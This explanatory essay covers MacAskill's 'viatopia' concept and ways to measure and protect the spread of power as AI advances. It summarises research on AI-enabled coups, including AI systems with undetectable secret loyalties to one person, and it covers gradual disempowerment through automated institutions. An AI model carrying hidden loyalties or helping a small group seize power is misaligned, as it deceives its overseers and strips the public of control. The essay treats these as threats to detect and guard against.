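# How to judge whether a society is well placed to reach a good long-run future: who holds power, how widely, when it decides and how

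## What it means for a society to be well positioned

Viatopia is a stage on the way to a very good future. A society at this stage is on track for a near-best future, meaning one with at least 90% of the value of the best outcome people could realistically attain, though its members may not know what the best future would look like. The philosopher William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, formed the word from the Latin *via*, to mean "by way of this place". He briefly sketched the idea in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025). In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), he proposed viatopia as the aim for a period in which large companies are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains.

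Since long before AI, people have made choices that bind their descendants, based on moral beliefs that those descendants may find appalling. In an essay in *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the beginning of farming have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and that often even the victims did not see these arrangements as wrong. The present generation probably has similar blind spots. Sometimes no option is cautious. Suppose that vast numbers of conscious programs exist. If their owners may treat them like any other software, the result could be a moral disaster. If every copy gets a vote, the copies may soon outvote everyone else, which, for someone who prizes distinctively human values, would also lose almost everything. Such errors matter most where they lead to lock-in, a state in which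 some feature of society is impossible or very hard to change for a very long time.

One response is utopianism, which means working out the ideal society and aiming for it. MacAskill thinks its record is bad even leaving aside the atrocities committed in its name. Writers from Plato onwards have confidently described perfect societies, and later readers have found many of them repellent. He expects that a utopia designed today would fare no better.

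The opposite response is to do without a destination. According to MacAskill, Karl Popper recommended this as "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly later called it "protopianism". Reformers find the most urgent problems and solve them one at a time. MacAskill compares the method to a hill-climbing algorithm, a program that always takes the small step that leads upward and so never crosses a valley to reach a higher hill. He sees a lot to be said for the method, but doubts that it can cope when many huge problems arrive together. For example, it doesn't settle whether a society should speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow down and first improve its safety and its ability to coordinate, because both courses solve an urgent problem.

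In an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin objected that an AI that might kill everyone is also a near-term problem, so a piecemeal reformer would have reason to work on it. MacAskill answered that such a risk is harder to evaluate than poverty or disease, and that protopianism offers no way to rank one above the other. This is only partly convincing, because a piecemeal reformer could weigh each problem by its size, its probability and how hard it would be to undo, and would then give much of the same advice as MacAskill. A commenter on the essay called Simon made a similar point when he asked where the two outlooks recommend different actions. The clearest example MacAskill has given is that he would accept a later arrival of AI's benefits in return for a lower chance of locking in a very bad future. His view differs more sharply from utopianism, since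 a utopian might build an AI that follows one favoured moral theory and hand the world over to it, which MacAskill thinks is a very bad idea.

### The exact definition

MacAskill makes "on track" precise in a footnote. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Expected value is the average value of all the ways things could go, weighted by probability. A best feasible outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, so there is about a one in ten thousand chance of doing better. The probabilities are the degrees of belief a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would have.

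Half of something makes sense only on a scale with a zero. *Better Futures* supplies one: the extinction of humanity, with no morally valuable successor, has the value 0 and a best feasible future has the value 1. A near-best future scores at least 0.9. To place any other future *F* on the scale, one looks for a gamble that is exactly as good as *F*. If that gamble gives a probability *p* of a best feasible future and otherwise extinction, then *v(F) = p*. A society that faces the possible futures *F₁* to *Fₙ*, with probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, is then a viatopia if

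*p₁v(F₁) + p₂v(F₂) + … + pₙv(Fₙ) ≥ 0.5*

A well-positioned society has prospects at least as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. The table applies this rule to four invented societies. The last column applies MacAskill's variant for people who reject numerical values, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

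| What the society faces | Expected value | Viatopia by the 50% rule? | Viatopia by the variant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of 0.9, 40% chance of 0 | 0.54 | Yes | No |
| 0.45 for certain | 0.45 | No | No |
| 0.55 for certain | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| 60% chance of 0.9, 30% chance of 0, 10% chance of −1 | 0.44 | No | No |

The scale already allows for caution, although the first row looks reckless because a society with a 40% chance of ending in extinction, or in something no better, passes the test while one with a secure and fairly good future fails it. A future has the value 0.45 only if it is exactly as good as a 45% chance of a best feasible future with extinction otherwise. By the same measure, the society in the first row is as good as a 54% chance. People who would rather have the secure future are in effect saying that 0.45 is too low a value for it. If they raise the value to 0.55,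 the society with that future passes. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that one can consistently judge a gamble to be better and still think it wrong to choose it, for instance because nobody should take such risks on behalf of other people.

The third row is more awkward, because that society has no chance of a near-best future and yet counts as a viatopia. The short definition and the exact one give different results here. The fourth row shows that a modest chance of something much worse than extinction can disqualify a society that would otherwise pass. The line at 0.5 is not important in itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who apply the same threshold to single futures, say that there is nothing magical about it, and that a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as one from 0.45 to 0.55.

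By MacAskill's rough figures, the present world falls well short of a viatopia. He puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, and the expected value of the future, given survival, below a tenth of the best feasible. If the figures were exactly 80% and a tenth, the overall expected value would be 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise it only to 0.10. To reach 0.5 with that risk unchanged, the futures in which humanity survives would have to average 0.625. So on these numbers, preventing extinction is not enough to produce a viatopia, and most of the gap depends on what people do with the future if humanity survives.

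A civilisation could survive and prosper yet achieve little of what it could, because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, value may behave like a product of several factors, so that one bad factor spoils the rest. Six factors scored at 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is 0.021. In a toy model with five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected product is about 0.03, less than 7% of the roughly 0.48 reached by a future at the 99.9th percentile. The model illustrates what a society could expect if it left all five factors to chance, and isn't evidence about the actual future. It leaves out people who notice a failing factor and repair it, and the idea of viatopia is about a society's capacity to do that.

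MacAskill wants the concept to be usable by people who do not judge everything by its consequences, so he counts a society's whole history as the outcome. Someone who thinks no future can be near-best if a dictator, however benevolent, seized power to bring it about can include that judgment in the future's value. People who think futures can be ranked from worse to better but not given meaningful numbers can use the variant in the last column of the table. It is much stricter and can reverse the verdict, as the first and third rows show. Some moral views reject the idea of a value that is the same from every point of view. MacAskill suggests that people who hold these views instead compare states of society by expected choiceworthiness, or how strong the reasons are for choosing each.

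### What would put a society on track

Nobody can compute the expected value of a society, so the definition is useful in practice only if we can recognise features that tend to raise it. MacAskill borrows from John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, including health, intelligence, freedom of thought, free choice of occupation and wealth. By analogy, *societal* primary goods are things that benefit a society whatever future its members aim for. MacAskill's provisional examples are material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

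A society can have all of these and still head in a poor direction. MacAskill therefore adds conditions that help it to steer. People should keep a wide variety of futures possible, and be able and motivated to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win out in public deliberation over time. Decision procedures should help people achieve what they value, and the whole arrangement should be hard to overturn.

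David Mathers, another commenter, asked why anyone who is bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The essay's analogies offer an answer. A teenager with no career in mind can still see that a good education keeps careers open, and people lost in the wilderness do well to climb to where they can see the terrain. This reasoning works for the plainest items, since almost any plan for the coming centuries goes better without a catastrophic pandemic. It works less well for technological capability, which creates new dangers and which people with some religious and conservative outlooks blame for eroding virtuous ways of living. It hardly works for the condition that better arguments should win because, as Wei Dai objected under the same essay, people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks solving this would take a breakthrough in understanding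 how to reason about philosophical questions, one convincing enough that everyone came to accept it.

The best-known proposal for such a state is the long reflection, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted before the word viatopia existed. It is a stable period in which humanity, safe from calamity, debates what a good life and a flourishing society would be before making irreversible choices. MacAskill now treats it as one candidate among several, including Robert Nozick's framework of many communities that people are free to leave. MacAskill also advises against building a long duration into the concept, since superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might not take long. One reader of the essay instead proposed a society that never settles on a final answer and only keeps improving its ability to improve. The exact definition allows this if the outcome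 is a society's whole history, because an endless series of revisions can then be a near-best future too.

### The four questions

Mathers also noticed that the essay's lists contained nothing about the concentration of power or wealth. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill put this first among the issues to settle. Power here means the ability to affect what happens in society, by force, law, wealth or control of technology, whether or not one has a right to it. He named four questions and stressed them more than his own answers, which he said keep changing.

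Power could be held by a single actor or shared equally by everyone on Earth, and nearly every real arrangement lies somewhere between. Many people think justice requires an equal say, and would want it even if it brought no better results. Others would accept power being held by fewer people for the sake of safety, because they fear a world in which any of a large number of actors could release an engineered disease.

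The beings who hold power could include the members of one country, all living humans, AIs, or people not yet born. Some may be only partly included, with legal protection but no property, or property but no vote. People who believe that AIs have no moral status, meaning no interests that count morally for their own sake, won't see giving AIs power as good in itself, though they might still agree to it to keep the peace.

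A society can make its major decisions at different times. It can settle its constitution within a decade and leave the ownership of distant star systems open for centuries. Waiting appeals to people who expect to learn something, but a believer who is already certain of the truth sees it as mere delay. It also matters what is being delayed. Tristan Katz, commenting on the essay, held that the priority should be to put off superintelligence itself until people can make it safe.

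A society can make decisions by voting, by deliberation, or through markets and auctions. Existing societies mix these methods, and the proportions can vary without limit. Some people value democratic procedure for its own sake, and others only for its results. A defender of markets may care about prices only because they let people with different aims each get more of what they want.

### Who chooses, and by whose values

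A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected to the word "we", arguing that if humanity could hold a productive discussion about where to go, it would already have done so. The reader concluded that the hope of a useful consensus is itself utopian. Another reader asked how the companies that build AI and the people it may replace could agree before the changes are irreversible.

Two points in the interview suggest a reply. Wiblin compared viatopia to the founding of a country, where people who disagree about the laws may still agree on how to make them. MacAskill gave the example of the American Constitutional Convention where, as he recalled it, about forty people debated for three months and settled on procedures that left room for experiment and later amendment. He also thinks that groups with different moral views could trade with one another, so nobody would have to choose one view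 over the others. Both points reduce the amount of agreement a society needs, but some is still necessary because somebody has to convene the convention and enforce the trades. The second reader's worry about time also remains. But the concept is useful even where no collective chooser exists. A legislature, a company or a voter can ask whether a single measure makes a good long-run future more or less likely, much as a doctor can use the idea of health without a world health plan.

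But the convention was also unrepresentative. Its delegates were all white men, and many of them owned slaves. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), a chapter that dates back to a 2021 version, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a similar complaint about the study of existential risk, the field concerned with human extinction and comparable losses. They wrote before the viatopia essay, but their argument applies directly to it. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field. This approach combines the aim of maximising total wellbeing with the hope of surpassing human biology and an overriding concern for the far future. Few people share these views. In a survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes maximising wellbeing. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a 2007 survey, 90% were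 male.

More fundamentally, Cremer and Kemp argue that if a catastrophe is whatever destroys a large part of the future's value, somebody has to say what is valuable before anyone can identify a catastrophe. Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe and only then reflect on its values. Cremer and Kemp answer that this order cannot work, because the steps toward safety already involve choices between conflicting values, such as whether slower technological progress is a danger or the remedy. They also distrust expected value in this area, since the probabilities are guesses and the numbers can hide the moral assumptions of whoever supplied them.

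One of the chapter's own examples shows how far MacAskill's definition is open to this criticism. Suppose humans live on Earth, sustainably and as equals, for the next billion years without major technological progress. On a view that adds up wellbeing across all lives, this future is worth almost nothing compared with one that fills a galaxy with flourishing people, and a society heading for it is nowhere near a viatopia. On a view that prizes equality and a lasting home on Earth, it may be close to the best feasible future. Whether the society meets the definition therefore depends on the moral view used to judge it. MacAskill accepts this premise, since *Better Futures* states that "best feasible" is relative to a moral view. He replies, in effect, that this is the reason to aim for a state in which many moral views can flourish, and that committing to one vision today would be a great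 mistake.

How serious the criticism is depends on how the concept is used. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view isn't necessarily false, and the early opponents of slavery were a small minority too. They also accept that nearly everyone would reject some futures, such as a nuclear winter, and suggest starting from dystopias that most theories of value condemn. A society can make some progress on judgements of that kind without settling what is best. But any claim that a particular society has crossed the 50% threshold depends on a moral view, and the person making the claim should say which.

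## How to measure the spread of power, and what could narrow it

Whether power is widely spread in a country like the United States depends on which kind of power one counts. Nearly every adult citizen there has a vote. But *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that the wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by American households, and the poorer half own 1%.

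At least four kinds of power need to be measured separately. Formal rights include voting, standing for office and going to court. Wealth determines what people can buy, hire and invest in. Military force, which here includes the police, can compel people to obey. Control of AI systems means deciding whom the systems obey, who may use them and when they stop. A society can distribute each kind differently. It might have universal suffrage, a few very rich families, an army under one commander and two companies that train every advanced AI. People can also use one kind of power to gain or defeat another, since money pays for campaigns and an army can annul an election, but no fixed rate converts one kind into another. A single total would therefore hide what matters most, which is whether the people who hold one kind of power can override everybody else.

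### Counting power-holders

The effective number of power-holders turns a list of shares into a headcount. If the shares are *s₁* to *sₙ*, written as fractions that add up to 1, then

*N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)*

If ten people hold a tenth each, *N* = 10. Shares of 50, 30 and 20% give 1 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6, so power is as concentrated as it would be among 2.6 equal holders. Squaring the shares makes the large ones dominate the result. In the American example, the 9% of households just below the top own 39% of the shares, and the next 40% own 6%. Even if holdings were equal within each group, the effective number of owners would be only about 3.2% of the number of households. Any inequality within the groups lowers it further.

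The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote is decisive, meaning that a winning coalition would fail without it. Suppose A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20% of the votes and a proposal needs 51%. Three coalitions can pass it: A with B, A with C, and all three together. Both members of a two-member coalition are decisive. When all three agree, only A is decisive, because B and C have just 50% between them. A is therefore decisive three times, and B and C once each, which gives an index of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. By this measure, B has no more influence than C, even though it has 50% more votes.

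| Shares of A, B and C | Effective number | Banzhaf index with a quota of 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 49%, 31%, 20% | 2.66 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 2.63 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 51%, 29%, 20% | 2.60 | 1, 0, 0 |

A shift of two percentage points in vote share can give one of three equally powerful voters complete control while barely changing the effective number. The measures disagree because the effective number depends only on each person's share of a resource, while the Banzhaf index also depends on the rule that turns the resource into decisions. The effective number suits wealth fairly well, since someone with a fifth of the money can usually spend it without anyone's agreement. On the board of a company that controls a powerful AI system, power depends almost entirely on the quota, the share of votes needed to pass a decision.

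The Banzhaf index also has a weakness, because it treats every coalition as equally likely. If B secretly takes orders from A, the three equals in the top row are already a dictatorship, but neither formula will show it. The formulas also don't measure whether people can remove a ruler. Two countries whose presidents hold all executive authority both have an effective number of 1, even if one president would leave after losing the next election and the other would arrest the winner.

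### How many people can dismiss their rulers

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts to rate governments on hundreds of features. It classifies a country as an electoral democracy if elections are free, fair and regular, the winners actually govern, and the opposition can compete on reasonably equal terms. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive.

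*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Twenty-one countries are so close to the dividing line that there could be anywhere from 84 to 105 autocracies and from 74 to 95 democracies. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies and 7% in liberal democracies. Government is becoming more autocratic in 44 countries, home to 41% of humanity, and more democratic in 18. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India's 1.4 billion people would account for most of that fall, so the size of the fall depends heavily on how India is classified.

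How far democracy has declined depends on how countries are weighted. When every country counts equally, Timor-Leste as much as India, the average score on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, is back at its 1995 level and 10% below its peak. Weighted by population, the average is back at its 1978 level and 30% below its peak. Weighted by the size of each country's economy, it is more than 36% below its peak and at its lowest for over 50 years. Nord and colleagues mostly use the population-weighted average, which is the natural choice for asking how many people can dismiss their rulers. The economic average is more useful for asking how much of the world's wealth lies in countries whose governments are accountable to voters.

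V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy. Its score for legislative constraints on the US president fell by a third in 2025, while its scores for US elections stayed stable. These scores are expert judgements, but they illustrate how a legislature can become less able to restrain a president even while voters can still remove one.

### Rulers who no longer need people

All of these governments, including the most autocratic, still depend on human labour. Dean Ball, who leads an OpenAI team that studies how free societies could adapt to AI, argued in 2026 that AI may end this dependence. He was writing in a personal capacity about a technology his employer builds.

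Ball's argument starts from the state's monopoly on legitimate force, which has always depended on soldiers, police and officials to exercise it and on taxes on people's work and production to fund it. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate, which is why the philosopher David Hume thought that rulers have nothing but opinion to support them. Ball expects that autonomous systems could replace soldiers and police, software could take over much of the bureaucracy, and the output of data centres could replace wages as a source of revenue. A government with all three would no longer need to bargain with its population. People would then have lost most of their power, even if elections continued and the constitution still promised every right.

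Hume applied his remark to despots as well as to free governments, and the V-Dem figures are consistent with it. Roughly three quarters of humanity live under governments that need soldiers, officials and taxpayers but fall short of electoral democracy. So a ruler's dependence on people limits oppression but doesn't guarantee democracy.

Oil gives a rough test of what happens when a government's revenue stops depending on its people's work. The Gulf monarchies live largely on oil, and Nord and colleagues place them among the most autocratic countries in the world, which fits Ball's argument. But Norway also has large oil revenues, and it has one of the three highest scores for liberal democracy. It was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the change if they are in place first. Norway still needs human police and officials, though, so its experience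 can't show what would happen if a state no longer needed them.

Ball's outcome would require machines to replace all three groups and the ruler to control those machines. If engineers at a few companies could switch the machines off, the ruler would depend on those engineers instead, and power would narrow from millions of people to thousands. Early signs would include a falling share of public revenue from taxes on work and fewer people able to stop a police operation by refusing to take part.

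Trammell and Patel doubt that political power has to follow economic usefulness. People can have a say because their labour is needed or because they could do great damage, and Trammell and Patel think the ability to do damage may remain widespread after labour is no longer needed. A commenter who co-wrote a paper on gradual disempowerment replied beneath their essay that the weapons involved mostly endanger people and would hardly threaten a state that runs on machines. The commenter added that if such threats did work, a state would have reason to treat a large, free population as a danger. This seems the stronger argument, because rulers who share power only out of fear of their subjects have a motive to disarm them.

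### Seizing power with the help of AI

Anyone planning a coup today needs other people to carry it out, and many of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could remove this obstacle. The paper, which MacAskill summarises in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), describes three dangers. AI systems could be loyal to a particular leader instead of to an institution. They could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. Or a small group could have sole access to systems far better than everyone else's at strategy, cyber-warfare or weapons development.

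Hidden loyalty would make any simple count of power-holders unreliable. An army that buys a fifth of its AI systems from each of five suppliers has an effective number of 5, but if all the systems secretly obey one person, the real number is 1.

The analysis describes what could happen, not past cases. Such a seizure of power would require that AI systems control enough force or infrastructure to overcome resistance, that no rival has comparable systems, and that overseers notice too late. Outsiders can check some of this in advance by asking whether the armed forces use several suppliers, whether more than one branch of government supervises military AI, and whether security rules limit even a company's senior executives. A bad answer would be evidence of weak safeguards, not of a plot, but it would come early enough for a legislature to act.

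MacAskill also describes how power could narrow without a coup. Whoever builds superintelligence must decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then decide wherever the rules are unclear. If AI soon did almost all of the economy's work, the board could grow into something like a world government, and its members would decide whether to hand power back to others. This depends on very fast progress in AI software that rivals cannot match. If it happened, the spread of power in the world would depend on how votes were divided on one board, where a percentage point might matter as much as it does in the table above. An early sign would be a rule that lets a few board members change the system's instructions without outside consent.

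### Wealth after labour

Political power could also narrow if ownership becomes more concentrated. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit, since the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, capital and labour complemented each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. Capital owners' share of national income in developed countries has ranged from 20% to 40%.

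The crucial quantity is the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when their relative prices change. In a standard textbook model,

*capital's share ÷ labour's share = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)*

where *K/L* is the amount of capital per worker and *c* is a constant. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and more capital means a smaller share for its owners. If σ is above 1, their share grows. Suppose they start with 30% of income and capital per worker increases a hundredfold. With σ = 0.5 their share drops below 1%, and with σ = 2 it rises to 81%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that, at least in the United States, capital does not easily replace labour. They expect robots and AI that can do all work to change this.

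Incomes would then be about as unequal as ownership. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest figure on record for income in any country is 0.63. Differences in saving and returns would also compound. If two equal fortunes grow by 10% and 8% a year, the first will be about six times as large as the second after a century. Some of the best returns are also closed to small investors, and private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

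Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, could stop the spiral. They expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, because a democracy would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work. But if the government only paid everyone an allowance, incomes could be equal while a few people still owned all the factories. To spread power as well, it would have to redistribute the capital.

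The economist Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that the prediction of limitless inequality assumes an extreme case. Labour's share of income falls to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital per worker grows without end. In the example with σ = 2, even a ten-thousandfold increase in capital per worker leaves workers with about 2% of income. For capital to keep growing, its returns must always exceed what savers demand, perhaps 3 to 5% a year, plus the losses from machines going out of date. Rapid progress in AI makes those losses larger. Albrecht thinks the owners' share could settle at 50, 60 or even 70%, and that in such an economy a tax on capital would hurt workers. His objection weakens the prediction of limitless inequality but is less reassuring about power, because at 70% owners would receive more than twice as much as workers, although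 workers could still strike.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises if one adds several they leave unstated. Humans must remain the main owners of capital and be able to make sensible decisions in a world where AIs outmatch them. Governments must be able to collect taxes, and everyone must respect property claims indefinitely, even claims to whole galaxies. He finds these assumptions implausible. If the law allows AIs to own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it, because they would be the best investors. *On owning galaxies* likewise attributes the belief that shares in an AI company will one day buy galaxies to a lack of imagination.

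Guive Assadi gave the best counterargument in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview. He thinks AIs would leave human property alone even if humans contributed nothing, because taking it might disrupt the capital markets that the AIs also rely on. Mowshowitz points out that groups with property have often robbed others who were rich but powerless while respecting one another's claims. Assadi's argument therefore holds only if AIs cannot cleanly separate human property from their own, or if each AI fears that its own property would be taken next. Trammell and Patel foresee a few human heirs owning the world, and Mowshowitz foresees AIs owning it, but most people would lose their share in either case.

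The owners' share of income is the most obvious early sign, and Trammell and Patel note that it has lately reached 44% in American business outside farming. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, proposes a more specific "power shift" index:

*S = (income from AI labour + income from AI-owned capital) ÷ all income*

The index *S* runs from 0 to 1. In his simplest model, each of the four inputs (human labour, AI labour, human-owned capital and AI-owned capital) receives a fixed share of income, which depends on the technology. If those shares are 30, 30, 20 and 20%, then *S* is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 however many AI workers firms add. The model therefore can't forecast how fast power will shift, though a statistician could track the index over time. The index also doesn't show who collects the income from AI labour. A value of 0.9 could mean that five families own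 the AI systems or that every citizen owns an equal part, so the index is most informative when reported with the effective number of owners.

### Losing influence step by step

People could also lose power without anyone setting out to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that ordinary incentives could slowly erode human influence over the systems society depends on, even without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile machine. Suppose a benefits office lets an AI draft its decisions. At first staff check the drafts, later they sign them unread, and eventually the office stops replacing staff who leave. Each step saves money, and an office that refused would look wasteful. If courts, banks and newspapers do the same, people may no longer be able to change society's direction.

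In Ball's account, a ruler gains the power that the public loses, but in this case perhaps no human gains it. The usual measures would also not show the change, since everyone would still have an equal vote and elections might still be fair.

The co-author who commented on Trammell and Patel's essay says human control of the state depends on humans doing the state's thinking, humans staffing its security forces, and the population being able to revolt or vote. The commenter expects all three to weaken at about the same time as labour's share of income falls. Culture also shapes what people want, so if AI systems came to steer culture, people might be content with whatever the systems provided. Opinion polls would then show satisfaction even where people had lost control.

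*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to estimate how long such a decline would take. In its simulation, within 15 to 20 years institutions lose the human skill they would need to recover, or within 25 to 35 years if they adopt common remedies such as formal ways to contest AI decisions. The simulation uses no data, so these numbers only reflect the equations and settings Sahoo chose. The mechanism is more plausible than the timing. Officials who stop making decisions gradually lose the ability to judge them, which makes it harder to take the work back from AI.

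This process depends on several conditions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. They do, but a pause in research might not stop the process, since offices could go on adopting existing systems for years. Organisations that keep people in charge must also lose out to competitors, and governments must fail to agree on rules that would protect those organisations.

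An agency could watch for early dependence on automated advice by recording how often its officials overrule it. A falling rate is ambiguous, because the advice may have improved. The agency would learn more by switching the systems off for a week and seeing whether the staff can still do the work.

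## Whether widely spread power leads to a better future

Spreading power among more people doesn't in itself make them more likely to use it well. Suppose *N* power-holders have equal shares, and each independently has a 10% chance of using their share well. Let *x* be the fraction of power that is used well, and *f(x)* the value of the resulting future, from 0 if nobody uses power well to 1 if everybody does. If value is proportional to *x*, so that *f(x)* = *x*, the expected value is 0.10 for any number of holders. With a single ruler, there is a 10% chance that the value is 1 and a 90% chance that it is 0, while with thousands of holders it is almost certain to be close to 0.10.

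The number of holders matters once value stops being proportional to the share used well:

| Number of holders | *f(x) = x* | *f(x) = √x* | *f(x) = x²* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.011 |
| Very many | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.010 |

Spreading power replaces a gamble on one ruler with something close to the gamble's average. This helps if each additional share of power used well adds less value than the last, and hurts if it adds more. Suppose a tenth of power would be used well if it were spread, while a single ruler would have a one-in-ten chance of using all of it well. The gamble's expected value is then a tenth of the possible value. If value grows with the square root of the share of power used well, spreading power produces almost a third of the possible value, so it is better than the gamble.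 If value grows with the square of that share, spreading power produces only a hundredth, and the gamble is ten times better.

The shape of the curve relating resources to value depends on what makes a future good. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish moral views that a limited amount of resources can satisfy from linear views, on which twice the resources always produce twice the value. People with easily satisfied views could get a near-best future from a small fraction of all resources, so their curve rises steeply and then flattens. On a linear view, a tenth of the resources produces a tenth of the value, unless its holders can trade with others for something better. Such trade is the main reason to expect the curve to rise early.

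The share of power in good hands matters more if people who use power badly can also ruin what others achieve. For example, a group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from a group that does. If even a few such threats were carried out, they could destroy most of the future's value on moral views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones. Nearly all power would then have to be in good hands for the future to be worth much.

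The model also assumes that holders make their mistakes independently, although people who grow up in the same culture tend to make similar ones. If the correlation between any two holders' mistakes is ρ, the share of power that *N* holders use well varies as much as it would with *N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)* independent holders. At ρ = 0.2, this equivalent number never exceeds five, however many holders there are. Variety of outlook therefore matters as well as the number of holders.

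Concentrating power could also change the 10% chance that a holder governs well. To beat a very large number of holders with a 10% chance each, a single ruler would need a chance above 32% on the square-root curve, but only above 1% on the square curve.

### Whether reflecting people would agree

If everyone who thought carefully enough came to the same correct view of what is good, and wanted to act on it, it would matter much less who held power. Even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely, and were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed it.

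Rule by the dictator would be safe only if people's views converged widely, converged on the truth, and moved people to act. The last condition is more demanding than it sounds, because people must want whatever is good, not only the particular things they now think good. Someone who fights poverty and wouldn't change course after learning that something else mattered more doesn't meet it.

People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these help with almost any aim, so the agreement reveals little about what people want for its own sake. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure malaria. With advanced technology, the first might choose an undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would think close to worthless. People have also done very little moral reflection so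 far, and small differences between their views could grow as they reflect more, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation while the church was under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

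Moorhouse and MacAskill give two reasons for caution about treating past moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery and the change in attitudes to women, as grounds for optimism. Modern people will naturally approve of whatever process produced modern values, and many of these gains came from groups who protested and went on strike on their own behalf. The second point is a reason to spread power, since people with some power can make others listen. But spreading power doesn't help those who won't protest for themselves, such as chickens or digital minds designed never to complain.

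Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning. But politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and a ruler could ask an AI how to achieve a fixed aim without asking whether the aim is right. Great wealth might make people more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. By the essay's rough figures, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some selfish desires also have no limit, such as collecting galaxies or building ever more shrines to oneself.

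Forethought's main argument is a dilemma about moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. If realism is true, the moral truth may well seem alien to us, and people who learn it may not care, or may avoid learning it for fear of being changed. If realism is false, nothing draws people with different starting points to the same conclusion. Even two converts to classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness, would have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. A small difference on any of these could make each one's ideal future nearly worthless to the other.

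The argument is stronger against people who reject moral realism than against realists. Against realists, it relies on a guess that the moral truth is far from common sense, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if realism is true. Someone who believes that the moral truth is close to common sense, and that anyone who understands it will be drawn to it, can reasonably put a ruler's chance well above 10%. But acting on that estimate would mean risking the future on a disputed theory.

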